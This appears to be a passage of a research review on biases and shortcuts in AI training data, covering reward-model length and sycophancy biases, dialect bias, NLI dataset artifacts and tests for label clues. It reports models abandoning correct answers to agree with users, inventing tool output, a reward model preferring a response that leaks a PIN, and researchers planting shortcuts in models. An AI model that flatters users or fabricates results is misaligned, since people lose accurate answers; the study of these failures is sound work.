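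Replacing human annotators with language models could make some biases worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose between the responses. These models, which newer ones have since replaced, chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Correcting one bias alone

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that subtracting points for length, the obvious remedy for a length bonus, can shift the problem to another feature. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from 2024, with a reward model and a penalty for each token. They repeated the training four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

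| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, which suggests the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to favour confident responses. Shorter responses may also have left the model less room to work out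 the right answer, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

A penalty on length could also affect sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so favouring short responses could favour sycophantic ones. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

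Removing a length bonus can also overcorrect, because length is partly a fair sign of quality. Lamparth and colleagues tested an existing correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But developers need a reward model to choose between responses to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five models favoured shorter responses after correction. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original length preference had been in either direction. When the corrected models chose among candidate answers, results improved in some cases and worsened in others.

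Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or removes useful information, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test response. The outcome depends on which features occur together in the responses of the language model being trained. For example, a length penalty will lower quality if the model's longer responses tend to be better, and raise it if they tend to be worse. To find out, a developer has to use the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its responses, then measure quality and several other features in the output. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough to establish success by this standard.

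### The dispute over sycophancy

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on human preferences. In a 2024 study, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. Shapira and colleagues also cite OpenAI, which attributed a change in one of its models' behaviour to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals. They offer a theory of how even a small preference for agreement could grow during training. It remains unclear how far annotators favour undue agreement, and whether models learn most of their sycophancy from preference data.

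In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far each response in three preference datasets agreed with the user. Because agreement is appropriate when the user is right, the model also graded whether the user's claim was valid. On a sample of 299 responses, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92% of the time.

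The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
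| Impossible to verify, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the claim that annotators simply like flattery, but it does not rule out preference data as a cause of excessive agreement in models. In Chatbot Arena, the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, where agreement is least appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model trained on a dataset in which users are mostly right could learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

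The overall gaps look small partly because the two responses in many pairs were equally agreeable. When they differed, annotators chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the length example, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. If the responses were otherwise equally good, a reward model trained on a 59% preference would learn to add about 0.36 to the more agreeable response's score. But the responses often differed in quality too, because agreeing with a valid claim can make a response better.

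The differences between datasets may come from how researchers collected them. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged responses as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena recorded votes from users of an open website. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study how their values differed. The datasets also contain different mixtures of requests, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the annotators or their instructions.

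Written instructions can introduce sycophancy when a language model judges responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the social harmony criteria, the judge was to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B using criteria that either emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with emphasis and 36.9% with suppression, and it was higher with emphasis for every value. But the team had picked values likely to produce this effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others.

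### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second question by running three tests on three open models after each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated opinions, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures undue validation in personal advice.

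| Test | Model | After learning to predict text | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
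| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. Most of the increase in agreement with opinions and in undue validation happened before preference training. The models were most likely to abandon correct answers before any fine-tuning.

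To look for causes in the data, Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model, then measured how strongly the training examples produced it. In all three models, the four datasets that produced it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. But for every model, the pattern was stronger in preferred responses than in rejected ones, so the preference data favoured sycophancy, even though training on that data did not consistently increase sycophancy in the tests.

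These results are strong evidence against preference training as the main source of sycophancy in these three models, but weaker evidence about human preferences in general. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data was written by other language models that had already gone through preference training. A preference for agreement could have reached the data that way. The three models are also small, and they learned from preference pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO) or a related method, without a separate reward model, so the results may not carry over to RLHF.

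The tests are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' rule, which predicts little amplification of sycophancy when a model already agrees almost every time, as SmolLM3 did with users' opinions after supervised fine-tuning. The rule also predicts that preference training will reduce sycophancy where corrections score higher. The contribution of preference data to sycophancy therefore depends on the dataset and on what the model has already learned.

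### Annotators under strain

An annotator's state of mind might also affect which responses they choose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional support and validation. The paper presents no direct evidence that this has happened. Most of what is known about psychological strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation, where workers repeatedly view violent or abusive material.

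Such an effect would be a systematic error, so it would not average out. Their calculation illustrates its possible size. If 20% of judgments come from annotators under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating response, the overall rate rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% gives that kind of response a bonus of about 0.12, which training can enlarge, as in the earlier table.

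Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments carry about as much information as those of 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether choices drift during a work session or after annotators see many distressing prompts, while allowing for changes in the prompts and guidelines. This requires timestamps and annotator identifiers, which preference datasets often lack.

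### Dialect in reward models

Preference labels can also carry group bias. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on gender-biased preference labels and found that ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias. Rewards built from separately scored criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, reproduced much less of it.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English (AAE). The study used 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. A reward model is accurate when it scores the better response higher. Rule-based software translated the prompts and responses into AAE by changing grammar and spelling.

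Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?". One model correctly favoured a refusal to the original prompt but favoured a response that revealed a PIN when the prompt and responses were in AAE.

All 17 models also scored the translated responses lower than the mainstream English originals. The lower scores might reflect the translation as much as the dialect, since AAE speakers judged that the software preserved meaning well but rated its output only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The accuracy test also assumes that people would still prefer the same response after translation.

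Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 human-written AAE texts, mostly tweets, and versions that people had rewritten in mainstream English. Six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAE and two showed no significant difference. These texts avoid the problems of machine translation, but they are not replies to prompts, which reward models normally score. Neither test alone can establish how the models treat natural AAE in conversation.

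When the prompt was translated into African American English (AAE), all 17 reward models scored a reply in mainstream English higher than one in AAE. Training with such scores would discourage a language model from answering in the user's dialect. Some users may prefer replies in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Misjudging which response is more helpful or safer is a clearer fault in a reward model.

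Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the preference datasets used to train these models and consider this a plausible partial cause of the drop in accuracy, but they did not test it by adding AAE and retraining. Some annotators misread the dialect when labelling toxicity, and similar misreadings could also have affected the preferences. The experiments do not separate these two possible causes.

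## What models learn from the clues, and where they fail

A spurious correlation in a dataset does harm only if a model relies on it. Ordinary training makes this likely, because any rule that fits the data lowers the average error.

### Why a clue that is usually right wins

Suppose 1,000 training examples contain a clue that points to the right label in 900 of them. A model that follows the clue is right 90% of the time. Another model compares the sentences but is still learning, and it gets 85% right whether or not the clue is right, so following the clue works better on the training data. On new data where the clue is right only half the time, the first model drops to 50%, while the second stays at 85%.

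In the 900 examples that fit the clue, following it gives the same answer as understanding the sentences, so a model can learn which rule is correct only from the 100 exceptions. The usual training penalty for an example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With two labels, guessing gives a penalty of 0.69 per example. A model that always gives the clue's label a probability of 90% has a penalty of 0.11 on each of the 900 examples and 2.30 on each exception, an average of 0.33. The exceptions account for 71% of the remaining penalty, so further training concentrates on them. The model may then learn the task, but it may also memorise the exceptions or find a second clue that identifies them. Without exceptions, the clue alone could bring the penalty close to zero, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from.

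Real datasets can have very few exceptions to a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261. A model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would be right 89% of the time, and its mistakes would lower its accuracy on all 392,702 training pairs by less than 0.07 percentage points. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right with another shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation. That leaves 128 exceptions, about one in every 3,000 training pairs.

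In experiments on images, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that models learned a shortcut more easily when it correlated more strongly with the correct label.

### Easy and hard pairs in SNLI

Given only the hypotheses, a classifier correctly classified 67% of SNLI's test pairs. Gururangan and colleagues called the pairs it classified correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". They then tested three of the best NLI models of the time, which took both sentences as input and had been trained on the full training sets.

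| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The MultiNLI columns cover the kinds of text that also appear in its training data. Results on other kinds of text were similar.

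Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on the clues and that researchers had overestimated progress on the task. The gap of about 20 points on SNLI supports this, but the models used more than the hypothesis. The hard pairs are the ones the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that relied only on the same clues would have scored close to zero on them, while DIIN got 72.7% right.

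The hard score is also an imperfect measure of ability. In many hard pairs, the clues point to the wrong label, which can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. Mislabelled pairs are also more likely to end up in the hard group, because a wrong label is less likely to match the clue. DIIN's accuracy on pairs with no clues was therefore probably between its hard and easy scores.

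### A test where word overlap misleads

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models had learned any of three shortcuts for deciding that a premise entails a hypothesis.

| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis... | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" | "The doctor paid the actor" |
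| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" | "The actor danced" |
| is a complete phrase or clause in the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" | "The artist slept" |

For each rule, the team wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it described something odd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

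Four models trained on MultiNLI did well on its test set and on the HANS pairs where the rules work. The last three columns show their accuracy on the pairs where the rules fail. Random guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

| Model | MultiNLI test | HANS, rules work | Same words | Unbroken run | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
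| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models almost always answered "entailment", and the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain why. The sentences are harder than MultiNLI's, but crowdworkers who passed a basic check were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). They averaged 76% overall, and three people with linguistics training averaged 97%.

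BERT's failures probably came more from its training data than from its design. Other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on non-entailment examples made by swapping the two. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, BERT scored close to 100% on HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%.

BERT could also replace one shortcut with another. In another experiment, the team left some sentence types out of the added data, including passive sentences that entail the hypothesis. BERT then got none of those passives right, perhaps because the added data still included many passives with the opposite label.

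### Clues that models ignore

Models do not always use the correlations in their training data. *UNMASK* tested ten surface clues from MultiNLI on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar model trained on much more text. BERT relied on nine of the clues and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although that combination multiplied the odds of one label by ten.

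Word overlap also misled RoBERTa less than BERT. After training on MultiNLI, RoBERTa averaged 74% on HANS, compared with 52% for BERT. But when the researchers trained both models to detect toxicity in the Civil Comments data, RoBERTa did no better with words for social groups. They split the test comments mentioning each of eight identities into a toxic set and a harmless set, making 16 sets in all. RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst set was 56%, and BERT's was 59%.

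More pretraining may help with one clue but not the other. Ordinary text has many sentences in which word order changes the meaning, but it also contains many insults aimed at the same groups, so training on more of it may not weaken the link between a group's name and toxicity.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Later language models can learn clues that are harder to see than a single word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examines sentence patterns, meaning the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 sentences stating facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. The sentences stated only that two things were associated, so the wording gave no hint of the subject.

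The table shows how accurately the models completed the facts in four conditions. In the opposites condition, the researchers kept the pattern but replaced words with their antonyms.

| Model size (parameters) | Training pattern | Opposites, training pattern | Same meaning, new pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 75% | 51% |
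| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 84% | 40% |

Changing the meaning hardly affected accuracy, but using a pattern from another subject roughly halved it. Larger models were more accurate with a new pattern, but not with one they had learned to associate with another subject. The pattern alone was not enough, though, since filling it with random words of the right kind reduced accuracy to between 13% and 24%.

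This experiment shows that the models can learn such a link when researchers plant it. Shaib and colleagues also looked for links in existing models, using instructions from a public training collection. On a sentiment task with words swapped for synonyms, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% with patterns that suited the task and 48% with other patterns. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

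These gaps are weaker evidence than they appear. The team counted a pattern as suited to the task if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as foreign if it had not. A model that gets a prompt wrong will often get it wrong again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason for the mistake, so some gap was likely from the start. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm whether GPT-4o and Llama 4 were trained on the collection, and that they tested no reasoning models. They also found that borrowed sentence patterns could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

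### Accidental patterns in a chatbot's training data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced similar faults to actual training data. To turn a language model into an assistant, developers train it on many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing a request. Each dataset also has its own style, and the model can learn to associate that style with the behaviour.

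Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, shows several such connections:

- **Formal words and code.** The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions about language with computer code.
- **Mathematical formatting and imaginary tools.** In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the responses use a Python tool that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions increased its use of the tool by 50% and lowered its accuracy, because it often invented the tool's output.
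- **Layout and short answers.** Some training tasks have a fixed layout and ask for a "yes" or "no". When the researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2, barely changed.

They also tested one cause by retraining. About 250 examples in Tülu 3's training data corrected false claims about inventions, such as the claim in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to reject true claims in the same form and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining without such examples, or with added questions that contained true claims, reduced the error, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. As with word overlap in MultiNLI, the original data had too few examples in which the form of the question pointed to the wrong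 answer.

Murray and colleagues found comparable behaviour in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The cause is less certain in these models because their training data is not public. The prompts came from an automated search for failures, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. But when the researchers reworded the prompts, the models still failed in tens of percent of attempts in most experiments.

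### Shortcuts from examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a clue, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to every prompt example with one label. They then added the same clue to test texts with a different label, so a model that relied on the clue would get them wrong.

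The table averages their results for the OPT family of models over three sentiment datasets and one of offensive language.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy without the clue | Drop with a planted word | Drop with a planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
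| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Adding the clue only to the prompt or only to the test texts changed accuracy by less than five points, so the drop did not come simply from the clue making the texts harder to read. In prompts with eight examples, putting the clue in one example lowered accuracy more than putting it in four. Writing the examples in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible also worked as a clue, and real examples could more easily differ in style than contain a stray sentence.

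Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. Their 13-billion-parameter model did so with the planted word, but size made little difference with the planted sentence, and on product reviews the largest model's performance fell the least. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, cite several other studies in which size did not help or made the problem worse. They suggest that larger models are better at learning new rules from a prompt, including wrong ones.

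Most of this evidence comes from models that are several years old. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that adding examples to a prompt was not enough to stop models from using shortcuts in NLI, and suggested that step-by-step reasoning might help. Current models commonly reason this way, so the earlier results may overstate how much they rely on shortcuts.

### How far scale helps

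Larger models and more training text have reduced reliance on some of the crude clues. The best-documented case is word overlap, though models still rely on it to some extent. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' internal representation of a sentence was closer to that of a paraphrase in different words or that of a sentence with similar words and another meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, it was often closer to that of the sentence with similar words. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced these errors but did not remove them.

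Models built to compare meanings made almost no errors when the sentences named different people or things, but they did poorly when only a colour or the relation between two objects changed. Models showed a similar weakness on HANS when "the actor" and "the doctor" swapped roles. These results concern internal representations, and a model may still answer correctly by using the rest of its processing.

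*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models that process images and text, and found that the amount and selection of training data predicted resistance to spurious correlations more reliably than model size. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that accidental associations in training text can cause confident factual errors that persist in larger models.

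Researchers can still plant shortcuts in fairly large models. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" went with particular ratings. Further training to make the models' answers more consistent had almost no effect on the shortcut. Africa and Mani excluded attempts in which the model did not learn the planted behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often planting a shortcut in a large model fails.

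Scale therefore helps most when the additional text contains many exceptions to a clue. It helps less when that text repeats the same association, or when a small dataset used late in training introduces a new one.

### Inflated scores, failures on new data and unequal errors

A shortcut can inflate a test score, make a model fail on new data or cause more errors for one group than another. These problems can occur separately. In the example with 1,000 texts and 100 exceptions, suppose 200 of the texts come from a small group and include 80 of the exceptions. A model that follows the clue still scores 90% overall, but 60% on the small group's texts and 97.5% on the rest. If new data has the same mixture, overall accuracy will not drop, and only a comparison of the groups will reveal the problem.

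The evidence is most direct for **inflated test scores**, because the claim is about the tests themselves. The easy and hard pairs in SNLI show that clues raised the scores of leading models in 2018, but not exactly by how much. The Tülu 3 experiments show that accidental patterns can also lower a score if a benchmark's layout triggers the wrong behaviour.

Most evidence that models fail on new data comes from tests that researchers designed to make them fail. Few real texts resemble the sentences in HANS. Accuracy also fell on questions that did not follow the pattern in the annotators' instructions, but those questions came from the same datasets. The football tweets are a more realistic test because they were ordinary posts, and the classifier wrongly flagged most of them. But researchers ran that classifier themselves, and nobody has measured how many failures in working systems come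 from shortcuts.

The evidence for **unequal errors between groups** includes real posts and a system in public use. BERT averaged 93% accuracy on Civil Comments but 59% on its worst set of comments about an identity. Classifiers wrongly flagged harmless tweets more often when they were in African American English, and Perspective gave a harmless phrase in the dialect a very high toxicity score. Reward models also made more mistakes on text translated into the dialect. These studies measure model errors, but they don't show how many people had a post removed or received a worse answer as a result.

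## Testing a dataset for label clues and group gaps

Some tests for label clues and group bias need only the labelled dataset. Others also need a trained model, rewritten examples or a record of which group each text concerns.

| Test | What it needs | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input test | Labelled examples with separate parts | How well one part predicts the label | Clues that depend on both parts together |
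| Word statistics | Labelled examples | Which words go with which labels | Clues in word order, style or combinations of words |
| Edited examples | A trained model and altered texts with known labels | Whether predictions change when they should | Clues that the edits leave in place |
| Group error metrics | A trained model, reliable labels and each text's group | Whether errors differ between groups | Errors that the labels already contain |
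| Automated discovery | A trained model and a language model | Which named clues change predictions | Clues that a line of code cannot describe |

### Hiding part of the input

A model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses could correctly predict about two thirds of the labels. A high score on a partial-input test like this one shows that this part of the input contains information about the label, but it doesn't identify the clue, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out.

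A low score from a model that reads only the hypotheses doesn't prove that a dataset is free of clues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). They made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis then appears once with each label, so the hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance. But the premise now gives away the label, so a model that reads both sentences can get every example right without understanding either.

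Testing the premises alone would expose that flaw, so they also built a version whose flaw would not show up when testing either the premises or the hypotheses alone. They added a code word to each premise and each hypothesis, and only the combination of the two words determined the label.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
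| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word goes with all three labels equally often, but a model could memorise the nine combinations.

SNLI contains clues of this kind. A BERT classifier that read only the hypotheses was right 70.1% of the time. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the extra word let it solve 15% of the examples it had got wrong. For example, the word "camera" was enough to make it label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, because the children in similar training captions were smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues regard the whole gain as an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person, but some of the gain may be legitimate. If the last noun is "beach" and the hypothesis puts the same person in an office,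 the noun is real evidence of a contradiction.

High scores have also become harder to interpret. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave reasoning models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The models did surprisingly well, sometimes by using shallow shortcuts and sometimes by inferring the likely question and then answering it. Inferring the question takes skill, so a high score alone doesn't show that a dataset is flawed.

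*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, looks for shortcuts by a majority vote of three language models that see only the answer options. Models given the full question were much more accurate on items that models could answer from the options alone. But when the toolkit took into account how the models had found the answer, accuracy was slightly lower on items with shortcuts than on the rest.

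### Checking whether a model uses the clue

A clue in the dataset may not affect a model that receives the whole input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with proposing to check this directly by altering examples and seeing whether the model's answers depend on the part it supposedly ignores.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, ran a check of this kind on logs of AI agents carrying out long tasks. The dataset's creators had inserted an error at one step of each log, and a language model judge had to find that step. For an agent that plays text games, choosing the last step with any written reasoning was right in 310 of 311 logs (99.7%), because the way the creators inserted the error also stopped the agent's reasoning at the faulty step.

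Xu and Gao then had another language model write plausible reasoning for the later steps. The clue now pointed to the end of the log, although the error had not moved.

| Judge | Accuracy on the original logs | Drop after the clue moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, not trained on these logs | 58.8% | 4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, not trained on these logs | 57.2% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on these logs (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 30.9 and 35.7 points |
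| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on these logs (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 points |

The added text lowered a simple classifier's score by 9 points, even though the classifier read each step separately and could not tell where the reasoning stopped. Only drops well above 9 points are therefore good evidence of a shortcut. The models trained on the dataset's labels had learned the clue, and the others had not. A partial-input test would not have shown this difference, because its result would have been the same for all of them.

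The trained judges seldom chose the last step after the change. Of the 310 answers that had matched the clue, at most 26 changed to follow it, and the judges that answered wrongly picked various steps after the error. A researcher who checked only whether the answers followed the clue would have missed how much the models depended on it.

Another check is to measure a model's accuracy on the examples that a clue-based classifier gets wrong, as Gururangan and colleagues did with the "hard" pairs in SNLI. On a second set of agent logs, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read only the words of the current step each got 82 of 163 cases right. Both were right on only 36 of the same cases, and GPT-4.1 solved 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed. Their totals matched only because of the dataset's mix of cases. The classifier did better on errors that researchers had inserted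 (65.7% against 48.1%) and much worse on errors that agents had made on their own (20.0% against 54.5%).

### Counting words

Word statistics can identify the clues that a partial-input test leaves unnamed. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = ln[p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))] = ln[p(label given the word) / p(label)].

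A PMI of 0 means there is no link between the word and the label. If three labels are equally common, a word that appears with one of them 40% of the time has a PMI of ln(0.4 / 0.333), or 0.18, with that label. The maximum is ln 3, or 1.10, for a word that appears with only one label. Every word that occurs just once in the dataset reaches this maximum, so ranking words by PMI alone puts typos and unusual names at the top.

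To pull the scores of rare words towards 0, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the counts before calculating PMI. The number 100 is a matter of judgement, and a different number would produce a different ranking.

Gardner and colleagues replaced the ranking with a statistical test, which follows from their model of biased collection. Let p be the share of a word's n occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ the share expected if there were no link. Then

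z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the number of such deviations between the observed share and the expected one. In a three-label dataset, p₀ is 1/3. If a word appears with one label in 40% of its 900 occurrences, z is 0.0667 / 0.0157, or 4.2. With the same share of 1,800 occurrences, the denominator falls to 0.0111 and z rises to 6.0.

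For a single word, a z above 2.3 would be significant at the 1% level. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so about 280 of them would pass that threshold for each label by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 1% by 28,000, which raises the threshold to about 5. The word with 1,800 occurrences passes and the word with 900 does not, although the link is equally strong for both.

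| Occurrences with the label | Occurrences with the other two labels | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 6.3 |
| 360 | 540 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 4.2 |
| 720 | 1,080 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 44.7 |

PMI measures how strongly a word is linked to a label, and z measures how strong the evidence is that the link isn't due to chance. A researcher needs both, because a very common word can pass the z test even when its link to the label is too weak to matter.

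In SNLI, the z-test flagged far more words than expected from earlier PMI rankings, including some very common ones. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose. "There", the first word of the true sentence in the worked example, had the highest z for entailment.

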